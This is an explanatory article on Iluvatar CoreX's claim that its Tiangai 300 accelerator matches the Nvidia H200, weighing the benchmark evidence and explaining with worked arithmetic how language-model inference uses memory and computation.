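# Iluvatar's claim that its Tiangai 300 accelerator matches the Nvidia H200

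## The company, the two chips and how a language model is served

On 28 October 2026 the Shanghai chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX showed journalists its Tiangai 300 (天垓300) data-centre accelerator running beside an Nvidia H200, and published benchmarks in which the Tiangai 300 matches or slightly beats the H200. The main figure comes from a July test in which the state-owned company Shanghai INESA measured the Tiangai 300's output per card at 1.05 times the H200's.

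The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026), reported that the Tiangai 300 did better overall in the live demonstrations. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) is more guarded, referring to "selected" workloads. Most of those workloads are inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. How useful a ratio of 1.05 is to a buyer depends on what an accelerator does during inference, and it spends much of that time fetching numbers from memory.

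### Iluvatar CoreX and the Tiangai line

Iluvatar CoreX, founded in 2015 according to China Daily (2025), makes general-purpose graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same property suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work. Iluvatar CoreX's *Annual Report 2025* divides its products into two main lines, Tiangai (TG) for training and Zhikai (ZK) for inference. The company still makes a loss. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under stock code 9903. It was the second Chinese graphics chipmaker to list there, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Climbs in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

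The first Tiangai chip, the Tiangai 100, went into production in 2021, and two more generations followed. The Zhikai 100 came out in 2022. This history comes from Cheng's *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval*, which KrASIA published and produced in partnership with Iluvatar. The article also repeats Iluvatar's statement that the Tiangai 100 already matched mainstream international products, so the 2026 claim is not the company's first of this kind.

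On paper, Iluvatar's early chips were far behind the H200. Iluvatar itself compared the Tiangai 100 and 150 with Nvidia's Ampere generation, the one before the H200's. TrendForce cited reported "total processing performance" scores of 2,352 for the Tiangai 100 and 3,040 for the Tiangai 150, and said a chip would need about 15,832 to match the H200. This measure, used in American export rules, is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H200 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, a little over five times the Tiangai 150's score. For the Tiangai 300 to match the H200, Iluvatar would have had to close a good part of that gap with new hardware. How much depends on the extent to which arithmetic speed limits inference.

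The Tiangai 300 is evidently the chip that Iluvatar CoreX lists in its filing for the first half of 2026 as "TG Gen 4", its new flagship, released in July. 快科技 reports that it has 144 GB of memory and supports number formats from 4 to 16 bits. It belongs to a line of training chips, although the case that it matches the H200 rests mainly on inference performance. The unit of comparison is the card, which is one accelerator board as sold and may carry more than one chip.

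### The H200 and the H100

Nvidia announced the H200 on 13 November 2023 and expected server makers and cloud companies to offer it from the second quarter of 2024 (Nvidia, 2023). It belongs to the Hopper generation, like the older H100. The US government approved the H200's sale to China at the end of 2025 (网易, *天垓300实测对标H200*, 2026), so some Chinese buyers may be able to choose between it and the Tiangai 300.

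The H200 and H100 are close to a controlled experiment in what memory is worth. Nvidia's specification pages for the H200 and the H100 give these figures for the versions that go into large servers:

| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Peak arithmetic at 16 bits, with sparsity | 1,979 teraflops | 1,979 teraflops |
| Peak arithmetic at 8 bits, with sparsity | 3,958 teraflops | 3,958 teraflops |
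| Maximum power | 700 W | 700 W |
| Link to other cards (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

A teraflop here is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the memory and the arithmetic units. The peak figures apply only with sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, so that the hardware can skip them. Most models do not have that pattern, so the figures need halving for most purposes. The calculations below use the H200's rates without sparsity, which Lenovo Press lists as 990 teraflops at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits.

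The H200 therefore does no more arithmetic per second than the H100, but it has about 1.8 times the memory and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Yet Nvidia advertises it as 1.9 times as fast at inference with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. It stores what it has learned in billions of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, which software loads into the accelerator's memory before taking any user requests. The software turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

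Attention lets a token draw on the text before it. From the token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to average the values. With the keys stacked in a matrix K and the values in a matrix V, the result for a query q is

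softmax(qKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions. A real layer runs many copies of this side by side, each with its own weights. These copies are its heads.

The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to bring the vector back to its original size. Most of a large model's weights are in these matrices. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore hold far more weights than it uses for each token. 网易 reports an estimate by Iluvatar for a model with about a trillion parameters, of which only 40 billion are active for each token.

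After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and sends it through all the layers in turn to get the next token.

An earlier token's keys and values stay the same when later tokens arrive, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Its size per token is 2 × (layers) × (key-value heads) × (length of a key) × (bytes per number), where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and keys of length 128. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, that makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte per token. At that rate, a conversation of 64,000 tokens would need 21 GB, though Llama 2 70B could not handle one that long. Many newer models compress the cache well below this size, but it still grows with the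 length of the text, and every user needs a separate one.

Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the card processes all the prompt's tokens together, since they are all available at the start, and finishes with a filled cache and the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the rest of the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the card has to go through all the layers once per token, adding one entry to the cache each time.

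In *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 describes prefill as generally heavy on computation, and decode as more sensitive to memory access and to the overhead of starting and synchronising tasks. The stages differ because the card has to fetch weights from memory before it can multiply anything by them. It can use each fetched weight for hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens during prefill, but for only one token during decode for a single user.

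### The cost of a decode step

Take a model with 40 billion active parameters and store its weights in FP8, an 8-bit number format that saves memory and time at some cost in precision. Each weight then occupies one byte, and one decode step for one user has to read 40 GB. On an H200 this takes at least

40 GB ÷ 4,800 GB/s ≈ 8.3 milliseconds

which caps the output at 120 tokens per second. The arithmetic is tiny by comparison. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the step needs 80 billion operations, and at 1,979 teraflops those take 0.04 milliseconds. For more than 99% of the step the arithmetic units have nothing to do. Doubling the chip's peak arithmetic would change nothing, while the H100's slower memory would stretch the step to 11.9 milliseconds.

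A long prompt reverses the balance, so that computation takes longer than reading the weights. Prefill on 64,000 tokens needs 64,000 times 80 billion operations, or 2.6 seconds of work at the H200's peak rate. Even if the prompt's tokens together used every expert in a trillion-parameter model, reading all those weights once would take about 0.2 seconds at the same bandwidth. Attention widens the difference, because the model must also compare each token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it.

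Operators make decode cheaper by serving many users in the same step. The card fetches a weight once and applies it to every user's current token. If reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, the slower of the two sets the pace:

| Users in the step | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, whole card | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 ms | 0.04 ms | 120 | 120 |
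| 32 | 8.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 3,840 | 120 |
| 200 | 8.3 ms | 8.1 ms | 24,000 | 120 |
| 400 | 8.3 ms | 16.2 ms | 24,700 | 62 |

Up to about 206 users, each newcomer is free. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra users only slow one another down.

This mostly explains why the H200 is so much faster than the H100. Bandwidth alone could make it at most 1.4 times as fast. But in Nvidia's Llama 2 70B comparison, which the company marks as preliminary, the H100 handles 8 requests at a time and the H200 handles 32, according to the small print. At 8 bits, the model's weights fill 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. The H200 can therefore hold more users' caches, so more users can share each reading of the weights.

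The table overstates the card's performance, partly because it leaves out the time needed to read the caches, which users do not share. With a cache the size of Llama 2 70B's, a user 64,000 tokens into a conversation adds 21 GB of reading to every step, which takes 4.4 milliseconds. Ten such users would add 44 milliseconds, five times as long as it takes to read the weights, and their caches would need 210 GB, more than the card holds. Long texts therefore reduce the benefit of sharing the weights among users, and for them the size of the cache can matter more than the number of active parameters.

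The table also puts the whole model on one card. A trillion weights at 8 bits take up 1,000 GB, so the model needs at least eight H200s, which together hold 1,128 GB. Splitting the model lets the cards read their memories in parallel, which cuts the 8.3 milliseconds to about one if the active weights are spread evenly across them. But the cards also have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, and each exchange takes time during which some cards may have nothing to multiply.

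The table assumes that all users need the same weights, which is true of a model without experts but not of an MoE model. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and the router sends each token to 8 of them, more or less at random. One user then needs 3% of the experts, and 32 users need about 64%. The card reads about 20 times as many expert weights to produce 32 times as many tokens, so most of the saving from serving users together is lost. At 128 users nearly every expert is in use, so more users add few extra weights to read, but each expert still receives only about four tokens per step, and multiplications that small use the hardware poorly. According to 雷峰网, MoE models save arithmetic but bring problems with small matrix calculations, the allocation of tokens to experts and the exchange of data.

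The minimum time for one user on one card is therefore 8.3 milliseconds, and real systems can be well above or below the table's predictions. The same calculation for the Tiangai 300 requires its memory bandwidth, which neither 快科技 nor 雷峰网 reports.

### Throughput and time to first token

Throughput is the number of tokens or images that a card or a whole system produces per second. It determines how many customers a given amount of hardware can serve. Time to first token is how long a user waits between sending a request and seeing the answer begin, including any time in a queue and all of prefill. Users also notice how fast the text arrives after that.

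Improving one of these can make another worse. For example, a card may be generating answers for thirty people when a new user submits a 64,000-token document. If the card processes the whole document immediately, the new user gets the first token as early as possible, but the other thirty answers stop for at least 2.6 seconds. The software can instead split the document into pieces and process them between decode steps. The thirty answers then continue more slowly, and the new user waits longer. An operator who cares mostly about throughput might also hold requests until there are enough to fill a step, which uses the hardware well but delays every user's answer.

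In the last two rows of the table, going from 200 users to 400 raises the card's throughput by 3% but nearly halves each user's speed. A tester who looked only at throughput would still prefer 400, so a throughput figure needs to come with the speed each user gets. Nvidia's product page gives such a speed, 66 tokens per second per user, with the H100's cost per token. Iluvatar gives one of its October results on the condition that user experience is equal on both cards.

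### Prefill-decode separation

If prefill and decode interfere with each other, an operator can run them on different cards. Engineers call this prefill-decode separation, or PD separation. A card in the prefill group first processes the prompt, fills the cache and produces the first token. It then sends the cache to a card in the decode group, which adds the user to its current batch and writes the rest of the answer. A long document no longer stalls other users' answers, and the operator can tune each group for its task.

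Transferring the cache between the two groups takes time. A 21 GB cache needs at least 0.16 seconds over the H200's PCIe connection, the standard link between a card and its server, which Nvidia lists at 128 GB/s, and at least 0.02 seconds over NVLink, at 900 GB/s. The arrangement is also harder to run. According to 雷峰网, the operator has to configure both groups, pass the cache between them and connect the routing and scheduling of requests, and the service as a whole can fail even when each component works.

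The ratio of prefill cards to decode cards has to suit the system's traffic, or expensive hardware sits idle. Suppose a decode card generates 4,000 tokens per second across all its users, and a prefill card runs the 40-billion-parameter model at the H200's peak rate. A request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer takes 0.32 seconds of a prefill card's time and 0.13 seconds of a decode card's, so the operator needs between two and three prefill cards for every decode card. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 4,000-token answer takes 0.02 seconds of prefill and one second of decode, so the operator needs about fifty decode cards for every prefill card.

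In such a system, throughput per card is the output of the whole installation divided by the number of cards in both groups. The INESA test's 1.05 is a figure of this kind, which 快科技 describes as end-to-end throughput under PD separation, converted to a single card. It therefore depends on the links, the scheduling software, the split between the groups and the mix of prompts and answers, as well as on the Tiangai 300 and the H200.

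## What Iluvatar announced in October 2026 and how it has been read

Iluvatar claimed to have beaten Nvidia's Hopper generation six months before the Tiangai 300 came out. In a roadmap published on 26 January 2026, the company said that its Tianshu (天枢) architecture, which the Tiangai 300 uses, had already outperformed Hopper in 2025, according to TrendForce's summary. Iluvatar planned to match and then surpass Blackwell, Hopper's successor, during 2026, and to overtake Rubin, the generation after that, in 2027.

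### The launch in July

Iluvatar launched the Tiangai 300 on 19 July 2026 during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. 证券时报's *天数智芯发布新一代通用GPU旗舰产品天垓300* describes it as the first product of a new in-house architecture. On the same day, 钛媒体's *天数智芯WAIC发布新一代通用GPU旗舰天垓300，对标Hopper* reported that it outperformed Hopper on three measures: time to first token was about 20% lower when the model works as an agent, communication delay during decode was 13% lower, and inference with Cosmos3 was 10% better.

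An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as reading a file or running a command. Each step is a new request with its own wait for a first token. If an agent makes 40 requests and waits three seconds each time, cutting each wait by 20% saves 24 seconds out of two minutes of waiting.

Communication delay is the time that cards spend exchanging intermediate results. Cutting it by 13% shortens a decode step by much less. If the exchanges take up 30% of the step, for example, the step becomes about 4% shorter. Cosmos3 belongs to Nvidia's Cosmos family of world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. Developers use these models for robots and vehicles.

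钛媒体 describes the chips used for comparison only as mainstream Hopper products, which could mean the H100 or the H200. The H200 has 1.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so on a task limited by memory bandwidth, a chip 10% faster than an H100 could still be a fifth slower than an H200. On a task limited by arithmetic, the choice would hardly matter, because the two cards have the same peak arithmetic rates. Most of the October figures are comparisons with the H200 specifically, which makes them easier to check but also harder to achieve.

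Shanghai INESA finished its test in the same month and measured 1.05 times the H200's throughput per card. This is the only result that Iluvatar did not measure itself. According to 雷峰网, the test covered four mainstream models and three types of scenario, and Iluvatar disclosed it. 网易 gives the same scope but describes the tester only as an authoritative third party. Neither article's text identifies the models or scenarios.

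### The media day in October

On 28 October Iluvatar invited journalists to Shanghai for an event called "From Model to World" (从模型到世界), where it gave the press its first demonstration of the Tiangai 300. Shan Tianyi (单天逸), who leads the company's work on AI and accelerated computing, compared the accelerator with an H200 on language models, image generation and video generation.

For the image and video runs, Iluvatar let the journalists choose the prompts. One asked for a cyberpunk picture of a girl with flaxen hair and a white dress walking on ice, and 网易 reports that the Tiangai 300 produced the first picture in four seconds. Another asked for a video in which Doubao, the character of ByteDance's chatbot, marries the cartoon dragon Nailong while dressed as a knight. On that task the Tiangai 300 had a throughput of 0.628 (网易 gives no unit), which was higher than the H200's, and it also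 finished sooner.

ServerNews' *Iluvatar CoreX заявила, что ИИ-ускоритель Tiangai 300 обошёл NVIDIA H200* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, gives figures for the image generation comparison. The Tiangai 300 generated 0.101 images per second and completed every task, while the H200 generated 0.086 images per second and completed 87.5% of tasks. However, the Tiangai 300 took 0.64 seconds longer over the task. 快科技 also lists GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu, among the live comparisons, but gives no figure for it.

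Besides the comparison with the H200, Iluvatar presented a training result against the older H100 and a cabinet containing 144 of its GPUs. It also compared the Tongyang TY1200, a much smaller product for robots and local computers, with Nvidia's Thor T5000. 雷峰网 reports that the TY1200 had 1.2 times the Thor's performance on two language models from Alibaba's Qwen family and 1.8 times on a Cosmos model. Working offline, the TY1200 took about six minutes to generate a five-second video.

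Shi Jiasheng (石加圣), the vice-president in charge of software, demonstrated AI agents that install and tune models on Iluvatar's chips. 网易 reported that the agents cut the time to set up a service with prefill-decode separation from an hour to 10 minutes, with one manual step. 雷峰网 reported a cut from about an hour to about 20 minutes, with two inputs from the operator. The journalists may have been describing different runs, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about these numbers, which come from a company's presentation as reported by people in the audience.

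### The inference results

These are the published figures that set the Tiangai 300's inference against an Nvidia chip:

| Workload | Tiangai 300's result | Compared with | Who produced the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service with PD separation, throughput per card | 1.05 times | H200 | Shanghai INESA, July | 快科技 |
| Attention with 64K tokens of context | 1.05 times | H200 | Iluvatar's laboratory | 快科技 |
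| MoE throughput, GLM-5.3 at 64K, equal user experience | 1.15 times | H200 | Iluvatar's laboratory | 快科技 |
| Time to first token for agents, 8K to 128K | about 10% to 30% lower | H200 | Iluvatar's laboratory | 快科技 |
| Multimodal generation, throughput | about 2% to 5% higher | H200 | Iluvatar's laboratory | 快科技 |
| Recommendation, throughput | 21% higher | H200, by implication | Iluvatar's laboratory | 快科技 |
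| Light computation in online services, delay | 26% lower | H200, by implication | Iluvatar's laboratory | 快科技 |
| Image generation at the media day | 0.101 against 0.086 images per second | H200 | Iluvatar's demonstration | ServerNews |
| Video generation at the media day | 0.628, unit not given; higher | H200 | Iluvatar's demonstration | 网易 |
| Time to first token for agents | about 20% lower | Hopper | Iluvatar, July launch | 钛媒体 |
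| Communication delay during decode | 13% lower | Hopper | Iluvatar, July launch | 钛媒体 |
| Cosmos3 inference | 10% better | Hopper | Iluvatar, July launch | 钛媒体 |

The figure 1.05 comes from two different measurements. INESA measured a complete service, from the arrival of a request to the end of the answer, while Iluvatar's laboratory measured only attention, which is one part of each layer. Faster attention speeds up the whole service by a smaller factor, because the rest of the work also takes time. If attention took half of the total time and everything else ran at the H200's speed, attention that is 1.05 times as fast would make the whole service only 1.02 times as fast.

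The 1.15 for GLM-5.3 is the largest throughput gain Iluvatar claims for a language model. It applies to a mixture-of-experts model with a long context, on the condition that users get the same experience on both cards. Without that condition, an operator could raise throughput by making each user wait longer. The reports do not include Iluvatar's definition of equal experience, which could be, for example, a minimum number of tokens per second or a maximum wait.

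July's 20% reduction in time to first token is in the middle of October's range of 10% to 30%, so the two results are consistent. A wait that is 10% to 30% shorter corresponds to a speed 1.1 to 1.4 times the H200's, well above the 5% throughput advantage for the whole service. With a long prompt, most of the wait for the first token is prefill, so the Tiangai 300 may gain more in prefill than in decode, although shorter queues or better scheduling could produce the same result.

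The recommendation figures concern online search, advertising and product suggestions, where a model typically scores many candidate items for each user within a fraction of a second and does not need to generate text. 快科技 and 网易 do not name the baseline again when they give the two gains, but both gains appear at the end of a list of comparisons with the H200.

At the media day, Iluvatar also reported 60% lower decode latency for a system in which the Tiangai 300 handles prefill and attention while another company's chip runs the experts. Because that system includes a second kind of chip, the result is weak evidence of how one Tiangai 300 compares with one H200.

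### How the wording changed

Iluvatar says the Tiangai 300 is the first Chinese general-purpose GPU to reach the H200's level in a measured test, and 快科技 and 网易 both repeat this wording. Huawei, the largest Chinese rival, calls its accelerators neural processing units rather than general-purpose GPUs, so a Huawei chip could have reached that level earlier without contradicting the claim. Iluvatar says only that its chip reached the H200's level, but 快科技 went further in its headline with 反超, which means to overtake a rival from behind.

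Reports outside China described the conditions more vaguely. Chinese reports tie the 1.05 figure to a typical deployment with prefill-decode separation, while ServerNews mentions only "typical deployment conditions". *Новый китайский GPU Iluvatar CoreX опережает Nvidia H200 в реальных тестах* (Jin, 2026), published on the Russian site iXBT, refers to a standard configuration with separate computing and serving components, which no longer describes the technique. It also lists GLM-5.3 among the models used for images and video. A reader who saw only these versions could easily mistake the result for a general ranking of the two chips.

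### The case for parity

Iluvatar and sympathetic Chinese trade press argue that peak figures are a poor guide to real performance. 网易 puts the average utilisation of AI hardware at under 20% in inference and a little over 40% in training. At 20%, an H200 delivers about 400 of its 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits. A chip with half the H200's peak rate would do as much work if its design and software let it reach 40%. Shan compared peak figures to driving on a flat racetrack and real workloads to rough ground, and said that customers need an off-road vehicle.

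This is consistent with how inference works, since a higher peak rate does not speed up decode for a single user. 雷峰网 argues that a machine's useful tokens per second are closer to what a buyer decides on than the theoretical rate on its specification sheet. INESA's figure measures useful output because it includes any time the system loses to memory, communication and scheduling.

Supporters also point to the breadth of the results, which tuning the chip for one famous benchmark would not explain. Iluvatar reports gains in attention, mixture-of-experts models, waiting times, images, video and recommendation, which use the hardware in different ways. 网易 concludes that the Tiangai 300 stands out in more than one module. The journalists' prompts support the same argument, because Iluvatar could not have prepared the pictures in advance.

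A claim of parity also tolerates more error than a claim of superiority. If the true ratio were 0.98 instead of 1.05, the headline about overtaking would be wrong, but a Chinese buyer could still treat the two cards as equals. Such a buyer may also be able to order the H200, which makes it a practical comparison. Jin notes that it remains one of the most powerful accelerators that American export rules allow into mainland China. According to 网易, the H200's legal return means that Chinese chips no longer compete in a closed market and that customers can hold both products to the same standard.

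This is a good argument for measuring real workloads, but a weaker one for treating these measurements as representative. The utilisation averages also aren't broken down by chip. If the H200 ran well above 20% in the tests, the Tiangai 300 had to make up a larger performance gap than the example suggests.

### The case for doubt

The Brazilian technology site TecStudio expressed the sceptical reading in a headline. Its article *Iluvatar CoreX diz que GPU Tiangai 300 supera NVIDIA H200* (2026) contrasts the company's claim to have beaten the H200 with the 5% advantage in the outside test. ServerNews, which belongs to the Russian publisher 3DNews, is less sceptical. Its headline attributes the claim of victory to Iluvatar, but the article reports most of the results without objection.

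The origin of the figures gives sceptics reason for doubt. Eleven of the twelve results in the table come from Iluvatar, which also decided which ones to publish. Its staff set up both machines for the demonstration, too. Journalists chose the wording of a prompt, but this gave them little control over the comparison, because the time an image model needs depends mainly on settings such as the size of the picture. The remaining result comes from INESA, a state-owned company that is independent of Iluvatar but is also from Shanghai and may want a chip from the city to succeed.

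The 5% gap is also small. At a ratio of 1.05, a buyer who needs the output of 1,000 H200s would need 952 Tiangai 300s. That saving is worth having, but a software update for either chip or a different mix of long and short prompts could plausibly cancel it. To judge how stable the 5% is, an outsider would need to know which models and scenarios INESA used, what software ran on the H200 and how much the result varied between runs. The published accounts give little more than the number of models and scenarios.

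A sceptic can accept every row of the table as an honest measurement without concluding that the chips are equal on workloads for which nobody has reported results. On that view, parity is a hypothesis with some evidence in its favour, and Iluvatar could easily strengthen the case by publishing the full test conditions.

### The case for looking beyond one card

Other observers pay more attention to software and whole systems than to whether the ratio is right. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026), a commentary from 2 November, accepts that the benchmarks have drawn attention to Chinese alternatives but says the wider competition is in chip design, software optimisation and system integration. Its headline names Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, as the challengers that aim at whole systems. Almost seven weeks earlier, before the media day, Li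 (2026) had written in *Beyond H100* that matching a high-end accelerator was no longer enough for Chinese GPU makers, which now also needed interconnects, software and clusters able to train ever larger models.

Much of what was shown at the World AI Conference, where Iluvatar launched its card, supported this view. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported that nearly every maker of computing hardware there was showing a rack-scale system, or "supernode", and saw competition moving from single cards to systems. Huawei exhibited one that links 1,024 cards and performs 10¹⁸ operations per second at 8 bits. That is slightly under 1,000 teraflops per card, about half the H200's rate, but the whole machine has the peak rate of about 500 H200s and is meant to work like one computer.

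Companies build such machines because the largest models do not fit on one card. Dong Longfei (董龙飞), a senior vice-president of the Beijing GPU maker Moore Threads, told 杨 that models are growing from hundreds of billions of parameters to several trillion, and that agents are pushing context from 256,000 tokens to a million or more. If the key-value cache took as much memory per token as Llama 2 70B's, a million tokens for one user would take up 328 GB, more than two H200s hold. Dong compared the cards to musicians in an orchestra, who may each play well and still have trouble playing together.

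Software raises a similar difficulty. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli of Moore Threads says that developers cannot be expected to learn different tools for every Chinese vendor because the cost is too high. She wants one set of code to run on all domestic hardware. A customer who has to rewrite and retune software for the Tiangai 300 does work that a throughput ratio doesn't measure, and may have to repeat it when switching to another Chinese chip.

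Several of these witnesses sell rack-scale systems, so they have a commercial reason to call them the new standard. But Iluvatar does not really disagree. It offers its 144-GPU cabinet alongside the single card, and Shan told journalists that no one type of chip will necessarily run the AI systems of the future. 雷峰网 takes the H200 result as proof that Chinese GPUs can compete on some demanding workloads, but adds that efficient systems, software and reliable delivery will decide whether customers keep buying. A result for one card can therefore be correct, and even necessary, but still not be enough for a buyer to choose a system.

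### Where they disagree

Those who accept the parity claim and those who doubt it disagree mainly about test design. They dispute whether the chosen models, settings and software put the H200 at an unfair disadvantage, and whether a 5% difference is meaningful. Publishing the full test conditions and having an independent party repeat the tests would narrow the disagreement.

They would do little to satisfy Li, who thinks a Chinese chip also has to work in clusters that train large models. Iluvatar's case is based mostly on inference, and its published training comparison uses the H100 rather than the H200. It is therefore still unclear whether the Tiangai 300 matches the H200 in training, where many cards must stay synchronized for weeks.

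They also disagree about cost. A believer in parity can multiply the result for one card by the number of cards, while someone who thinks in systems expects links, power and idle time to change the answer. That person cares about the cost per token of a whole installation, and Iluvatar has made a claim about that too.

There is also disagreement about software and supply. Even a chip that equals the H200 helps only customers who can buy enough of them and run their models on them without months of extra work. The demonstrations of automatic installation at the media day were an attempt to address the software concern.

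The claim also matters for US export policy. The H200 is a natural benchmark in China partly because Washington lets Nvidia sell it there. If a Chinese company can now make an equivalent chip in volume, American officials have less to gain by withholding the H200. If the Tiangai 300 matches it only on selected workloads, or is available only in small numbers, export controls still restrict what Chinese buyers can do.

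## How the Tiangai 300 is designed for serving large models

Iluvatar attributes the Tiangai 300's results to a design that targets the slow parts of inference. 雷峰网 lists attention and mixture-of-experts layers among these parts, and 钛媒体 also includes systems that split a model's work between groups of chips. An outsider can check whether the published gains are plausible by using fairly simple arithmetic to work out how much time each optimisation could save.

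### The Tianshu architecture

The Tiangai 300 uses the Tianshu architecture, which, according to 快科技, natively supports scalar, vector and tensor computation. Scalar units handle single numbers, such as loop counters and memory addresses. Vector units apply one operation to a list of numbers, and tensor units multiply blocks of matrices. 钛媒体 describes the chip as a SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads") design, in which one instruction drives many parallel threads, each with its own data. Nvidia's GPUs work the same way and also combine vector units with tensor units. The overall design is therefore conventional, and any advantage over the H200 has to come from the details.

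The Tiangai 300 supports FP4, FP8, FP16 and BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes than FP16 with less precision. The H200's tensor units have no FP4 mode, but software can still store weights at 4 bits on an H200 and expand them just before multiplying. This reduces the time spent reading them but not the amount of arithmetic. At the H200's bandwidth, storing 40 billion active parameters at 4 bits instead of 8 would cut the minimum time for a decode step from 8.3 to 4.2 milliseconds.

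In January 2026 Iluvatar said that Tianshu was about 20% faster on average than Hopper on workloads related to DeepSeek V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, and used more than 90% of its computing resources, according to Lin's *Iluvatar CoreX lays out GPU roadmap to surpass Nvidia by 2027*. 3DTested's *Newly-listed Chinese chipmaker targets beating Nvidia Rubin platform in just two years* reports that the 20% comes from Iluvatar's own tests. It attributes the high utilisation to an architecture that avoids redundant memory access and allocates work dynamically so that tasks compete less for the same resources.

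If the 90% refers to peak arithmetic, it would be very hard to reach in decode. DeepSeek V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. On a chip with the H200's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, each expert would need about 206 tokens per step to keep the arithmetic units busy, so each step would have to serve about 6,600 users. Only a large cluster serves that many together. Prefill can come much closer to 90%, and so can a single large matrix product timed in isolation.

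### Running softmax and matrix products together

In attention, the tensor units compute the scores, the vector units run softmax, and the tensor units then average the values. If these steps run one after another, the tensor units are idle during softmax. According to 雷峰网, the Tiangai 300 runs the matrix operations and softmax in parallel.

The steps cannot overlap for the same piece of text, because the average needs finished proportions. The software therefore divides the text into blocks and works on two of them at once. Suppose each matrix product takes 4 microseconds per block and softmax also takes 4. Without overlap, a block takes 12 microseconds. With overlap, the schedule begins like this:

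| Time (microseconds) | Tensor units | Vector units |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Scores, block 1 | Idle |
| 4–8 | Scores, block 2 | Softmax, block 1 |
| 8–12 | Average, block 1 | Softmax, block 2 |
| 12–16 | Scores, block 3 | Idle |
| 16–20 | Average, block 2 | Softmax, block 3 |

The tensor units never wait, so each block adds 8 microseconds instead of 12. Ten blocks take 80 microseconds instead of 120.

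These proportions are realistic for an H200. With keys of length 128, each score takes 512 operations in the two matrix products and one exponential in softmax. A Hopper chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second but only about 3.9 trillion exponentials, so the exponentials take half as long as the two products combined. At 8 bits, the products take half as much time as at 16 bits but the exponentials take the same time, so overlapping the two could save nearly half of the total time.

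Nvidia dealt with the same bottleneck by speeding up softmax itself. Its Blackwell Ultra chips compute exponentials twice as fast, which Nvidia says shortens softmax by almost 50% and reduces the time the tensor units sit idle between the two products. In the example, this would cut the time for a block without overlap from 12 microseconds to 10.

The H200 does not have the faster exponentials, but it can overlap softmax with the matrix products, as FlashAttention-3, an attention program released for Hopper chips in 2024, already does. Iluvatar's advantage over a well-tuned H200 should therefore be much smaller than the example suggests. Its result for attention with 64K tokens of context, 1.05 times the H200's, is consistent with that.

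Overlap helps mainly in prefill. In decode, the card spends most of its attention time reading the key-value cache. In Llama 2 70B, for example, eight queries share each key and value. An H200 takes about 107 trillionths of a second to read each key-value pair from the cache, 4 to do the matrix arithmetic and 2 to compute the exponentials. Overlapping softmax completely with other work would therefore save less than 2%. Models that compress the cache do more arithmetic for each byte they read, so they could gain more.

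Of the published results, overlap should therefore improve time to first token, which Iluvatar says is 10% to 30% lower for agents. But faster attention can explain only a little of this reduction. In a model with Llama 2 70B's dimensions, attention would account for about 7% of the prefill arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt, 37% for 64,000 tokens and 55% for 128,000. If attention at 64,000 tokens is 1.05 times as fast, total prefill time falls by less than 2%. Most of the reduction would have to come from faster feed-forward layers, quicker communication or better scheduling. It could also come from reusing caches, since each request from an agent usually repeats most of the text of the one before. This reasoning assumes that the 1.05 describes prefill, but the press reports do not specify the stage.

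### Small matrix products in mixture-of-experts models

In a model with 256 experts serving 128 users, each expert receives only about four tokens per decode step. Tensor units work on blocks of fixed size. If a block has room for 64 tokens, the other 60 places hold padding and more than 90% of the arithmetic is wasted.

The padding adds little time to each step. Suppose eight cards share a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, and nearly every expert is in use. Each card has to read about 125 GB of weights per step, which takes 26 milliseconds at the H200's bandwidth. The arithmetic takes about 8 milliseconds even with the padding, so it can finish while the card is still reading. Smaller blocks would save energy but hardly any time.

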